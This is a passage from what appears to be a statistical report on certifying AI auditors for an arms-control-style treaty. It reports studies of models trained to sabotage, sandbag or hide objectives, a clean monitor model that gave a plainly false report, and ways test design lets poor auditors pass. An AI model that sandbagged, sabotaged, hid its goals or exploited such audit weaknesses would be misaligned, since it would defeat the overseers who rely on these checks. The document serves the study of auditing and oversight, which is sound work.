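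*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested an audit on three versions of Anthropic's Claude trained to sabotage the company's work and two clean versions. The clean versions had also received extra training, and they misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models. One clean version, acting as a monitor, gave a plainly false report. The auditor still judged all five correctly, but Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that spotting the saboteurs would have been trivial if the clean versions had behaved as well as released models. A trial whose clean models behave too well therefore overstates the auditor's skill.

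Some clean models have flaws that closely resemble planted ones. For example, an image classifier may learn to recognise cows by the grass behind them, and an adversary could exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that such weaknesses were widespread in clean models and judged them as dangerous as planted ones. In their own tests on image models, Reese and colleagues found these natural weaknesses less effective than planted triggers, and concluded that they did not seem to be distorting the contest scores.

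Some clean models were much harder to clear than others. In nine of the first twelve TrojAI rounds, at least half of the teams wrongly flagged the same 4% to 14% of clean models. In one round, half of these models were trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, one of 11 collections in use. Reese and colleagues could not tell whether the reviews had created real weaknesses or merely confused the detectors. Either way, an organiser could raise or lower the false-alarm rate by choosing different clean models, so both states should help choose them.

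### Scoring a real flaw that nobody planted

An auditor's unexpected finding is sometimes correct. Sheshadri and colleagues searched 11,060 transcripts of their agent's investigations for behaviours they had not planted. In a fifth of the transcripts, the test model continued past the end of its reply and wrote the user's next message. The cause was a bug in the training data, which they corrected before retraining the affected models. If an auditor had reported this behaviour, the finding would have been correct but counted as a false alarm, because the behaviour was not in the answer key.

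Their search also suggests how to check such reports. The automated reviewer had flagged other oddities, but these recurred in fewer than 1% of about 17,000 repeated samples, so Sheshadri and colleagues treated them as probable flukes. The two states could write down before the trial what counts as a defect and appoint a referee to try to reproduce any disputed finding. For a clean model, a workable scoring rule would be:

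| Referee's conclusion | Score |
|---|---|
| The behaviour does not recur | False alarm |
| The behaviour recurs but is not a defect under the agreed definition | False alarm |
| The behaviour recurs and is a defect under the agreed definition | No score, and a new clean model replaces this one |

The replacement should apply to every auditor who examined the model, including those who cleared it. If the organiser discarded only the trials in which an auditor raised an alarm, the auditors who overlooked the flaw would keep credit for a correct clearance. The finding should not count as a detection either, because that would add a success to the miss-rate calculation when nobody knows how many similar flaws the auditor overlooked in other models.

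If an auditor reports a genuine but unplanted flaw in a planted-defect model and overlooks the planted one, the trial still counts as a miss. The false-alarm rate covers only clean models, so it leaves out any false claims auditors make about planted-defect models. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) compared two methods of getting models to describe their own planted behaviours. With one method, 59% of the responses confidently described a different behaviour, and with the other, 29% did. The hit rate hid many of these errors because a prompt counted as a success if any of its five responses was right. An organiser should record false claims about planted-defect models separately, since each could become a false accusation in a real inspection.

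## Pass marks and the errors they allow

The *pass mark* is the rule an organiser uses to decide, from an auditor's misses and false alarms, whether the auditor passes, such as 29 detections out of 29. Under any such rule, chance will let some poor auditors pass and make some good ones fail. Ultrasonic inspectors at American nuclear plants take a similar test, in which they must find cracks in test pieces before they may examine a reactor. According to *The Technical Basis Supporting ASME Code, Section XI, Appendix VIII*, a 2013 study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a test of finite size will inevitably produce both errors.

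### The operating characteristic curve

An *operating characteristic curve* plots the probability of passing against the auditor's true miss rate, *m*. When the pass mark is 29 out of 29, that probability is (1 − m)²⁹, which gives these calculated points on the curve:

| True miss rate | Chance of finding all 29 defects |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% |
| 1% | 75% |
| 2% | 56% |
| 5% | 23% |
| 10% | 4.7% |
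| 20% | 0.2% |

The number 29 was chosen so that an auditor who misses 10% of defects would pass less than 5% of the time. However, an auditor who misses one defect in 50 would fail 44% of the time, despite being far more useful to a treaty than one who misses one in ten. To have a 95% chance of passing, an auditor could miss no more than about one defect in 570.

A pass is much stronger evidence about an auditor's miss rate than a fail is. An auditor with a 2% miss rate is 12 times as likely to pass as one with a 10% miss rate. The 10% auditor is only about twice as likely to fail as the 2% auditor, so a rival who hears of a fail learns very little about which kind of auditor it was.

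Quality-control engineers call the chance of accepting a bad product the "consumer's risk" and the chance of rejecting a good one the "producer's risk". In an audit trial, the consumer is the state that relies on the auditor. The producer's risk falls on the auditor, and also on both states if they have few good auditors to choose from.

### A fairer pass mark

The organiser can protect good auditors by permitting a few misses in a longer trial. The four plans already worked out for a 10% ceiling differ in how often better auditors would pass, again by calculation:

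| Pass mark | 1% miss rate | 2% miss rate | 5% miss rate | 10% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 models, no misses | 75% | 56% | 23% | 4.7% |
| 46 models, up to one miss | 92% | 77% | 32% | 4.8% |
| 61 models, up to two misses | 98% | 88% | 41% | 4.9% |
| 76 models, up to three misses | 99% | 93% | 47% | 4.7% |

An auditor with a 2% miss rate is 21 percentage points more likely to pass a trial with 46 models than one with 29. Increasing the trial to 61 models adds another 11 points, and increasing it to 76 adds 6 more, so 76 is a reasonable place to stop if the states regard a 2% miss rate as good. The organiser can also end the trial at the fourth miss, which saves work without changing either error rate.

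None of these plans deals well with an auditor whose miss rate is 5%. Under the 76-model plan, that auditor would pass about half the time. A plan that passes such auditors 90% of the time and still excludes those with a 10% miss rate would need more than 200 planted-defect models. Before choosing a pass mark, the two states need to agree on one miss rate at which an auditor should almost never pass and another at which an auditor should almost always pass.

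The trial also needs a pass mark for false alarms on clean models. An auditor with a 2% miss rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would pass a trial of 29 planted-defect and 59 clean models only 31% of the time if no errors were allowed. Allowing three misses in 76 planted-defect models and three false alarms in 153 clean ones would raise that to 87% and keep the ceilings at 10% for the miss rate and 5% for the false-alarm rate, but the trial would grow from 88 models to 229.

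The engineers who designed the American reactor tests considered setting the pass mark by binomial confidence bounds but found that this would take too many samples. Instead, they chose thresholds from operating characteristic curves, which they called "power curves", drawn for tests with as few as five or ten samples. They accepted a weaker test because they assumed that candidates would arrive with proper training and long practice, so the test only had to screen out those who had not acquired the skill. According to the NRC, the test for the inspection procedure is harder than the test for the people who use it, because the procedure must detect every flaw within its scope, in a set that can approach 100 flaws. A rival state has less reason to accept a short screening test, because it would have to trust the candidates' training, which the other side may have provided.

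### Many candidates and repeated attempts

The 5% chance of a lucky pass applies to one auditor making one attempt. Suppose that twenty auditors, each with a 10% miss rate, take the 29-out-of-29 test. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.047)²⁰ ≈ 62%

Adding good auditors to the pool doesn't remove the problem. If two auditors have a 1% miss rate and eighteen have a 10% miss rate, the organiser should expect 1.5 passes from the good pair and 0.85 from the others, so more than a third of the certificates would go to auditors who should have failed.

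One remedy is to make everyone who passes take a second trial on fresh models. The chance that at least one of the twenty poor auditors qualifies then falls from 62% to 4.3%. Requiring 29 out of 29 in both rounds would fail many good auditors, since one with a 1% miss rate would pass both only 56% of the time. Two rounds of the 76-model plan give nearly the same protection, and an auditor with a 2% miss rate would pass both 87% of the time.

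Letting one auditor retake the test has the same effect as testing many candidates. An auditor with a 10% miss rate has a 21% chance of passing the 29-out-of-29 test at least once in five attempts, and a slightly better than even chance in fifteen.

EPRI's *Nondestructive Evaluation* (2008), a review from the Electric Power Research Institute, whose centre runs the American tests for reactor inspectors, reported that experienced, certified inspectors rarely had a pass rate above 50% at the first attempt and that many needed numerous attempts. In periodic re-examinations on one kind of crack, the pass rate averaged 57%. These low rates could reflect weak inspectors or a pass mark that fails good ones. EPRI suspects gaps in training and experience, and a British exercise in the same review supports this. In that exercise, 16 inspectors used ultrasound to search for 20 manufactured defects,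 and even the best found only 14. When candidates are that uneven, some of the weak ones will be certified if retakes are unlimited.

A treaty's retake rules should fix the number of attempts in advance and divide the 5% among them. If an auditor may try twice, each attempt should give an auditor with a 10% miss rate no more than a 2.5% chance of passing, which takes 36 models without a miss instead of 29. With five attempts, each would need 44 models. But retakes are an inefficient way to help good auditors. Two attempts at 36 models, with no misses allowed, could use 72 models and would give an auditor with a 2% miss rate a 73% chance of passing. A single attempt at the 76-model plan gives the same auditor a 93% chance.

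The limit on attempts has to cover everything that a sponsor enters. If each version of an AI auditor counted as a new candidate, a company could get around the limit by submitting twenty versions with slightly different instructions and putting forward the one that passed. Every attempt also needs new test models, and the organiser should publish all the results, including those of candidates who dropped out. Under the OPCW's *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* (1997), a laboratory that returns no results fails the test unless it announces its withdrawal before the end and gives a satisfactory explanation.

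Under the same criteria, a laboratory that makes an error must report the cause and the remedy before taking the next test. This makes it more likely that a retake will test an improved auditor rather than an unchanged one that might pass by luck. The organiser should still divide the 5%, in case the remedy doesn't work.

### NASA's 29 flaws

Generazio's *Directed Design of Experiments for Validating Probability of Detection Capability* traces the 29-out-of-29 pass mark in aerospace to work on flaw detection from 1976 and 1982. NASA then built that work into its standards for "fracture-critical" parts, in which a crack could cause a catastrophe. Its current rules are in *Nondestructive Evaluation Requirements for Fracture-Critical Metallic Components* (2023). The previous revision, as described in *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* by Koshti, Parker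 and colleagues (2021), required inspections for crewed spacecraft to have at least a 90% chance of detecting a flaw, with 95% confidence, which engineers call "90/95".

For five established techniques, including X-rays and ultrasound, NASA has tabulated the flaw sizes that inspectors can assume they will find without a demonstration. Inspectors who want to rely on finding smaller flaws, or who use another technique, must demonstrate that they can find them. One option is to examine at least 40 to 60 flaws of different sizes, so that a statistician can estimate the smallest size that meets the 90/95 requirement. The other is to examine 29 flaws of a single target size and find them all. Koshti and colleagues offer a method that needs fewer flaws because, they note, many NASA programmes have difficulty making even 29 suitable ones.

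A perfect score on 29 flaws of one size supports a claim about that size only. Generazio also wants evidence that detection improves as flaws get larger, because some instruments may do worse on a crack wider than the area they sense. An inspector who misses a flaw can add specimens at that size or accept certification for a larger, easier flaw. Choosing the larger flaw makes a pass more likely, but the certificate then covers less. An organiser of AI audits could likewise make passing easier by planting more blatant defects, so a certificate should state which defects the auditor had to find.

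Generazio also works through the two-miss plan in the table above, with 59 detections out of 61, and rounds the lower bound on the detection rate from 0.897 to 90%. Solving the binomial equation directly gives a lower bound just over 90%, so the plan does meet the requirement.

NASA also makes inspectors establish their rate of false calls (false alarms), but the standard sets no maximum. Koshti and colleagues note that false calls can cause delays, needless repairs and the scrapping of sound parts. They want each programme to agree on a limit with NASA's technical authority as part of the test plan, and they use 1%, with 95% confidence, in their examples. This flexibility suits an agency that bears the consequences of both kinds of error itself, but two rival states would need to write the limit into the treaty.

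### The chemical weapons laboratories

The OPCW spreads its examination over several tests. In each test, laboratories have 15 days to identify a handful of "spiking chemicals" related to chemical weapons in the samples they receive. A laboratory gets credit for a chemical only if it supports the identification with sufficient data, and the 1997 criteria call for at least two different analytical techniques. The OPCW fails any laboratory that reports even one chemical that was not in the sample and could not have formed there.

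A laboratory needs three A grades, or two As and a B, in its last three tests to qualify for real samples. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries, four of them temporarily suspended.

The OPCW (2025) published the results of its 56th environmental test in March 2025. There were eight spiking chemicals and 24 regular participants, of which 23 reported in time. The next two tests had seven chemicals each. The OPCW (2025) reported on the 57th in August of that year, and the OPCW (2026) on the 58th in March 2026:

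| Grade | Meaning | 56th test | 57th test | 58th test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Identified every chemical | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| B | Identified all but one | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| C | Identified more than it missed | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| D | Identified fewer than half | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| F | Reported a false positive | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| F* | Sent no report in time | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The share of regular participants with an A was 29%, then 12%, then 48%. Different laboratories took part each time, but the choice of chemicals also had a large effect. Of the 23 laboratories that reported in the 56th test, 16 missed chemical G (N,N-diisopropylethanimidamide). All five laboratories with a B missed only G. If the organisers had left G out and graded the other seven chemicals by the same rules, there would have been 12 As instead of 7, with 4 Bs, 2 Cs and 5 Ds.

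The results for chemical G also show that a remedial report may achieve little. The 57th test included a close relative of G, another ethanimidamide, and at least 11 of the 16 reporting laboratories missed it. Nine of the 16 had missed G in the previous test and so had to explain that error before taking part again. At least seven of those nine missed the relative.

A laboratory can fail for reporting a false positive even if it identifies most or all of the chemicals in the samples. In the 57th test, Algeria's laboratory correctly identified six of the seven chemicals but got an F because it also reported one that was not there. In the 50th test, Poland's laboratory reported all six spiking chemicals, five of them with sufficient data, but failed because it also reported two false positives (OPCW, 2022). The OPCW treats substances that were present but not deliberately added as "non-scoring",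 and five laboratories that reported one in the 50th test still received an A.

The strength of the three-test rule is easiest to see in an idealised case. Suppose that each test held eight chemicals, that all were equally hard to identify and that the results were independent. Three As would mean no misses in 24 trials, and two As and a B would mean one. The rule would then be a pass mark of "24 trials, up to one miss", and the upper bound on the miss rate, at 95% confidence, would be about 18% for a laboratory that only just qualified. Even a laboratory with three As could claim no better than 12%. The operating characteristic curve, leaving false positives aside, would be:

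| True detection rate | Chance of qualifying |
|---|---|
| 99% | 98% |
| 98% | 92% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 90% | 29% |
| 80% | 3% |

These calculations describe a hypothetical set of tests, not the performance of real laboratories. They suggest that the rule is lenient towards good laboratories and much more lenient than NASA's towards mediocre ones. A laboratory that detects 90% of chemicals would qualify 29% of the time, whereas an inspector who detects 90% of flaws would pass NASA's 29-flaw test less than 5% of the time.

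### Assurance beyond the score

The OPCW never relies on three grades alone, and its other safeguards give some protection against error. A designated laboratory needs outside accreditation of its quality system and must normally take a test every year. Under the chemical weapons treaty, at least two designated laboratories must analyse any sample that inspectors send off site.

The effect of repeated testing is the easiest to quantify. In the idealised case, a laboratory that detects 90% of chemicals has a 29% chance of qualifying on three tests, but only a 9% chance of both doing so and qualifying again on three new ones. Continued testing does remove laboratories from service. Poland's laboratory recovered from its F and was on the list in the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2024), but its three latest grades in March 2026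 were A, A and C, which fall short of the rule. Three other laboratories' grades also fell short, which matches the four suspensions. Algeria's laboratory was on the 2024 list but not the 2026 one.

However, the record contains fewer tests than it appears to. Under a 2015 decision, the OPCW can award an A to a laboratory that did not take part in a test. The French and Dutch laboratories each received two of their last three As this way. Such grades may be sensible for laboratories with a long record, but a statistician could not count them as trials.

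Accreditation covers matters that a detection score leaves out, such as whether a laboratory follows its procedures and keeps proper records. It is less clear how much accreditation adds to confidence in the miss rate, because credentials can be a poor guide to skill. EPRI cites a study of 32 candidates for the reactor inspectors' test, which found no positive relationship between years of experience and performance. If an AI auditing scheme counted accreditation as evidence of a lower miss rate, its operators would need to show that accredited auditors miss less.

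A second laboratory helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Fifteen of the laboratories that reported as regular participants in the 56th test had been on the designated list the previous August. On average, they failed to get credit for one of the eight chemicals, or 12.5%. If their failures had been independent and spread evenly over the chemicals, two laboratories chosen at random would both have failed on any given chemical only 1.6% of the time. But eight of the fifteen failed on chemical G, so a random pair would both have failed on that chemical 27% of the time.

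## How AI auditors have scored on planted defects

AI auditors have been tested in much smaller trials than NASA's inspectors or the OPCW's laboratories. Human teams have examined between one and five models per auditing game. AI agents have examined dozens, but the sets usually included no clean models. The binomial formula can be used to calculate upper and lower bounds on an auditor's error rates from the published counts. A *lower bound* at 95% confidence is the error rate below which an auditor would have less than a 5% chance of making at least as many errors as were observed. The bounds for these trials are this report's own calculations unless a researcher is named as the source.

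### Four teams and one model

In the game Marks and colleagues ran, three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective. If each team counts as one trial, the upper bound on the miss rate is 75%. At that rate, four teams would do at least this well only 5% of the time. The lower bound is 1.3%, so the result fits both an excellent group of auditors and a poor one.

The team that failed had only chat access, unlike the other three. Those three alone give a ceiling of 63% on the miss rate. The evidence for any single team is weaker. A team that missed 95% of defects would still win one game in twenty, so one win supports a ceiling no lower than 95%. All four teams examined the same model, so their results concern that model's defect and may not carry over to others.

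*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) observes that success relied heavily on samples of the training data. It is plausible that access decided the outcome, but the score alone is weak evidence for this. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was still a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access.

Better evidence comes from larger simulations, which show that the access an auditor needs depends on the defect. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each auditor's access to the model, number of queries and size. In one task, the auditor had to tell whether a developer had swapped a model's real answer for its answer to a different input. Across 1,500 small models, access to the inner layers was decisive in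 this task. When the auditor had to detect lies by four large language models, most of the improvement came from access to the first inner layer. But when it had to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people, extra queries and a larger auditor helped more than access did.

A team at Anthropic later built an AI agent to play the game that the four human teams had played. The agent won 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its first hypotheses, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the win rate to 42%. They had used this game while developing the agent, so these rates may not hold for other models.

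These rates allow a rough comparison with the human teams. An auditor who wins 13% of games would win three out of three only 0.2% of the time, so the three teams with full access were almost certainly better at this game than a single agent. An auditor who wins 42% would win all three 7% of the time, so three wins are not quite enough to show that the teams were better than the pooled agents.

The same researchers also built an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model at once. It brought out seven of ten planted behaviours, which puts its miss rate between 9% and 61%. That range overstates what the agent can do alone, because a person had to read through its many suspicious transcripts to find the real problems.

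An auditing game's difficulty can change when it is repeated on a new model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained the same hidden objective into a different base model. Two unusual ways of prompting had drawn out information about the objective in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model, but they drew out almost nothing from the new one.

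### Blind games with clean models

The UK AI Security Institute's exercise on sandbagging did include clean models. In the final game the auditing team examined two sandbagging models and three clean ones, first without permission to train them and then with it. Taylor and colleagues published the team's verdicts, from which the bounds follow:

| | Phase one (no training) | Phase two (training allowed) |
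|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging models missed | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Bounds on the miss rate | 2.5% to 97.5% | 2.5% to 97.5% |
| Clean models flagged | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Bounds on the false-alarm rate | 37% to 100% | 14% to 98% |
| Correct verdicts | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The team caught a different sandbagger in each phase. In phase one, it caught the model that underperformed only on hacking tasks but missed the one that underperformed broadly. The team was so sure of the broad sandbagger that it named that model as the only one of the five fit to deploy. Training the models in phase two exposed the broad sandbagger, but the team's suspicion of the hacking-only sandbagger fell to 49%, below the threshold for an accusation.

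Taylor and colleagues write that, with ten models and one team, they "cannot estimate quantitative detection metrics". The range in the miss-rate row supports this, since 2.5% to 97.5% excludes almost nothing. Combining the phases would not help, because they used the same models. The false alarms are more informative. In phase one, the team flagged all three clean models, which an auditor with a false-alarm rate below 37% would have less than a 5% chance of doing. The team therefore clearly judged these clean models poorly with the methods it used in that phase.

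Taylor and colleagues also asked whether the team could have won. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer restored its full performance every time. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking tasks or on one of the clean models. If it had, it would probably have caught the second sandbagger and cleared that clean model. Some false alarms would have been hard to avoid, because the same training sometimes improved the clean models too. Taylor and colleagues caution that methods that work once the answers are known may not have worked during the game.

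Auditors did much better in Anthropic's game with three saboteurs and two clean models. A researcher and an automated agent, working together, classified all five correctly within two hours. With so few models, that score supports upper bounds of 63% on the miss rate and 78% on the false-alarm rate. The saboteurs were also easy to catch by design, because nobody had trained them to hide their sabotage.

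The agent did far worse alone. Treutlein and colleagues found that its summary report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, so its miss rate could be anywhere from 14% to 98%. The agent generated about 2,100 transcripts, and its notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage. But many other transcripts showed milder misbehaviour, and averaging hid the clearest cases. The researcher found them by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. A certificate earned by the researcher and agent together would therefore be little evidence of how well the agent works alone.

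Anthropic's audits have since missed a problem that nobody planted. In an alignment assessment concerning cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its auditing before release had not warned it of misalignment as severe as it later found. An auditor who missed more than half of all defects could have achieved the perfect score in the game by luck, so the two results are consistent. The miss rate on real defects is still unknown, because it can't be calculated from one known miss without knowing how many other defects there were to find.

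### AuditBench

AuditBench has far more planted-defect models than any of the games with human teams. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each of 14 behaviours into four models, combining two ways of planting the behaviour with two ways of teaching the model not to confess it. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025 that is much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. It questioned each model until it had written 25,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), then submitted its ten guesses.

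They compared 13 sets of tools, with 896 runs for each, and the best tool gave the success rate of 58.0%.

A success rate of 58.0% means a miss rate of 42%. The 896 runs are not independent, because they repeat the same models and the models share behaviours. Treating them as independent would give confidence bounds on the miss rate of about 39% and 45%. Counting only the 14 behaviours as independent trials, with six missed, would give bounds of 21% and 67%. Both lower bounds are well above 10%.

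The average also conceals a wide gap between types of model. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups that had learned their behaviours from documents. Since the four groups are the same size, its average on the other two must have been about 31%. The choice of test models could therefore decide whether this agent passes a short trial:

| Source of five test models | Agent's success rate | Chance of finding five out of five |
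|---|---|---|
| Trained on documents | 85% | 43% |
| All four groups | 58% | 7% |
| Trained on example conversations | 31% | 0.3% |

These are idealised chances, which treat every model in a group as equally hard and the trials as independent.

Wang and colleagues tested an auditing agent on models with planted biases in medical decisions, giving it three attempts at each model. When the agent had no access to a model's internals, its success correlated strongly with how often the model stated its bias (correlation 0.79). An organiser who used only models that often state their biases would get high detection rates even from mediocre auditors.

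All 56 models in AuditBench have planted behaviours, and the agent was told to find one. The benchmark therefore provides no false-alarm rate, though results from one tool suggest it would not be low. The tool altered the audited model's internal activity to make it more honest, but the altered models often reported faults they did not have. The agent wasted effort on these false leads, and its success rate was 22.3%, compared with 35.5% using ordinary chat alone. On a clean model, the agent could easily have mistaken such a report for evidence of a real defect.

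### Newer scores

Most of the newer results come from better tools. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a model describe the behaviours it has learned. The standard AuditBench agent had a 59% success rate with this tool. They report 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best one, so the improvement may be only one percentage point.

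The same add-on appears far more successful under a looser rule that requires only one correct description among all its responses. It met that standard for 50 of the 56 models, a miss rate of 11%, compared with 41% for the agent that had to use those responses in an investigation. An auditor still has to decide which of the hundreds of self-descriptions are true and which are invented.

Shenoy and colleagues also tried the add-on on models from outside AuditBench:

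- They trained nine models to comply with harmful requests written in code. A procedure that condensed the add-on's answers into five guesses was right in 57.8% of runs. It was right at least once in five runs for seven of the nine models, and counting those seven as detections gives a ceiling of 55% on the miss rate.
- On the open copy of Marks and colleagues' model, the add-on brought out 16 of the 52 behaviours, against two without it. It never identified the hidden objective, so it would have failed the original game.
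- On the two sandbagging models from the UK exercise, 33.0% of responses described some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% on AuditBench models that do not sandbag. This is a promising signal, but two models are too few for a detection rate, and the comparison did not use the clean models that had fooled the human team.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports much higher success rates. With its improved honesty tool, the AuditBench agent succeeded 83% to 91% of the time, compared with 42% to 44% without such a tool. However, the test covered only the models trained on documents, where the best of the original tools already reached 83% to 87%. The gain is therefore large for honesty tools but modest compared with the best tool auditors already had.

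*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tests a new method on clean models as well as models with planted defects. The method briefly trains a suspect model on blatant examples of a behaviour while letting only a small share of its weights change. A model that already has the behaviour tends to pick it up faster. In each of five pairs of one planted-defect model and one clean model, the planted-defect model showed the behaviour more strongly, although ten kinds of prompting had failed to tell them apart. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the ordinary model they were built from.

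Twelve successes out of twelve would normally put a 22% ceiling on the miss rate, but Kane and colleagues already knew which behaviour to look for in each case and had picked AuditBench models that displayed their behaviours clearly. The share of weights that worked best also differed between behaviours, and an auditor would have to choose it without knowing the behaviour. Kane and colleagues state that they have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

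A stronger agent may still raise many false alarms. In *RSI Control* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol audited models that AI agents had trained and wrongly flagged 36% of the 42 that came from benign runs.

### Why poor auditors are easier to identify

Small trials can show that an auditor is poor, but not that it is good. If a treaty allowed a false-alarm rate of 5%, an auditor who met that standard would flag three clean models out of three only once in 8,000 attempts. The team that did so in phase one of the sandbagging game could therefore have been rejected on that result alone. Had the team cleared all three, its false-alarm rate could still have been as high as 63%.

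The same is true of misses. The middle column below gives the smallest number of misses that would rule out, with 95% confidence, a miss rate of 10% or less:

| Planted-defect models | Misses that rule out a rate of 10% or less | Ceiling after no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 2 | 63% |
| 5 | 3 | 45% |
| 10 | 4 | 26% |
| 29 | 7 | 9.8% |

Two misses in the first three trials are enough to reject the claim that an auditor misses at most one defect in ten. Confirming the claim takes 29 trials without a miss.

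A miss is stronger evidence about an auditor's quality than a detection, because good auditors rarely miss defects and mediocre ones still detect many. The best AuditBench agent of Sheshadri and colleagues misses 42% of defects. It is 8.4 times as likely to miss a defect as an auditor who misses 5%, while that auditor is only 1.6 times as likely to detect one. As evidence of which of the two is being tested, one miss therefore counts about as much as four detections.

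With its 42% miss rate, the agent would find five defects out of five about 7% of the time, if the trials were independent and equally hard. A perfect score on five models therefore does not rule out such an agent at 95% confidence, because it only puts the miss rate below 45%. A sixth detection would lower that limit to 39% and rule the agent out.

Five models can still make a useful screening test. If auditors had to succeed on all five to pass, the test would reject an agent like this one 93% of the time and pass an auditor with a 2% miss rate 90% of the time. An organiser could run this test first and save the remaining models for the candidates that pass.

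An auditor may also score poorly because of how the test models were chosen. The builders in the sandbagging exercise chose their models and tasks to defeat the auditing team. The team had raised no false alarms on three plainer clean models in the practice round. A sponsor whose auditor failed could reasonably object that real models are less misleading, unless both states had accepted the test models beforehand.

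A narrow failure is much weaker evidence of a high miss rate than a heavy one. An auditor that misses one defect in 29 fails the 29-out-of-29 test, but the lower bound on its miss rate is only 0.2%. The organiser is right to withhold the certificate because the auditor has not shown that its miss rate is below 10%, but should not claim that the rate is above 10%.

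## Trials that are not independent or equally hard

The binomial formula assumes a constant miss rate and independent results, and real test models violate both assumptions. Dependence between trials makes the ceiling on the average miss rate too low, but unequal difficulty alone does not.

### Unequal difficulty

Suppose the organiser picks each model at random from a large pool of easy and hard ones. Before each model is picked, the chance of a miss in that trial is the pool's average miss rate. If the picks are independent, the zero-miss formula holds exactly.

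If the set of models is fixed instead, the auditor has a separate miss rate on each one. The chance of no misses is then the product (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)…(1 − mₙ). For two models with miss rates *d* above and *d* below the average, *a*, this is

(1 − a − d)(1 − a + d) = (1 − a)² − d²

so any difference in difficulty makes a perfect score less likely. The same holds for any number of models, because the product of *n* non-negative numbers with a given average is largest when they are all equal (the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means). The chance of a perfect score is therefore at most (1 − a)ⁿ, and the usual ceiling is still valid for the average. For example, an auditor who misses 20% of defects on each of five models gets a perfect score 33% of the time. An auditor who always misses one of the five and always finds the other four has the same average but never gets a perfect score.

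*Confidence intervals for average success probabilities* (Mattner and Tasto, 2014) proves that, at 95% confidence, the one-sided Clopper-Pearson upper bound also covers the average miss rate after any number of misses up to n − 2. The upper bound therefore holds for a pass mark that allows three misses in 76 models. The lower bound fails when there is exactly one miss, which Mattner and Tasto found several published papers had overlooked. *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability* (Bancal and Sekatski, 2022) gives the corrected lower bound for that case, 0.05/n at 95% confidence. For one miss in 29 trials, the correction lowers the bound from 0.177% to 0.172%, which is too little to matter.

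For a fixed set, however, the ceiling applies only to the average over the models in that set. NIST calls performance on a particular test "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of questions the test represents "generalized accuracy". A rival needs the second kind of claim, because no state will hide a defect by copying one of the test models.

### Related models count for less

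AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviours, each planted in four models. An auditor whose methods suit a behaviour will probably find it in all four. With ordinary chat access, Sheshadri and colleagues' agent identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to mistaken users in only 17 of 64.

Suppose an auditor finds all 56 defects. If the trials were independent, the upper bound on the miss rate would be 5.2%. But the set contains only 14 behaviours, so the result is weaker evidence about hidden behaviours in general than the same result on 56 unrelated models would be.

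Survey statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*, the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an average. Let *r* be the correlation between the auditor's results on two models in the same group. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they always match. In a group of *b* models, each result contributes its own variance, *v*, and each of the b(b − 1) ordered pairs contributes a covariance of *rv*. The variance of the group's total is therefore

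bv + b(b − 1)rv = bv · [1 + (b − 1)r]

If the trials were independent, it would be *bv*, so the design effect is 1 + (b − 1)r. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the *effective number of trials*, the number of independent trials that would provide as much information.

With r = 0.5 and groups of four, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, and the 56 trials are worth 56/2.5 = 22.4. Putting the effective number into the zero-miss formula gives these calculated ceilings for a perfect score on all 56:

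| Correlation within a behaviour | Design effect | Effective trials | Ceiling on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 56 | 5.2% |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 32 | 8.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 22.4 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 4 | 14 | 19% |

The method is approximate, because two auditors whose misses are equally correlated can have different chances of a perfect score. In simulations of grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues drew each group's success rate from a beta distribution. Under that model, a correlation of 0.5 would give a ceiling of 9.9% instead of 12.5%. The least favourable pattern of misses with the same correlation gives 12.5%, so the design effect is cautious for groups of four.

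### Finding the correlation

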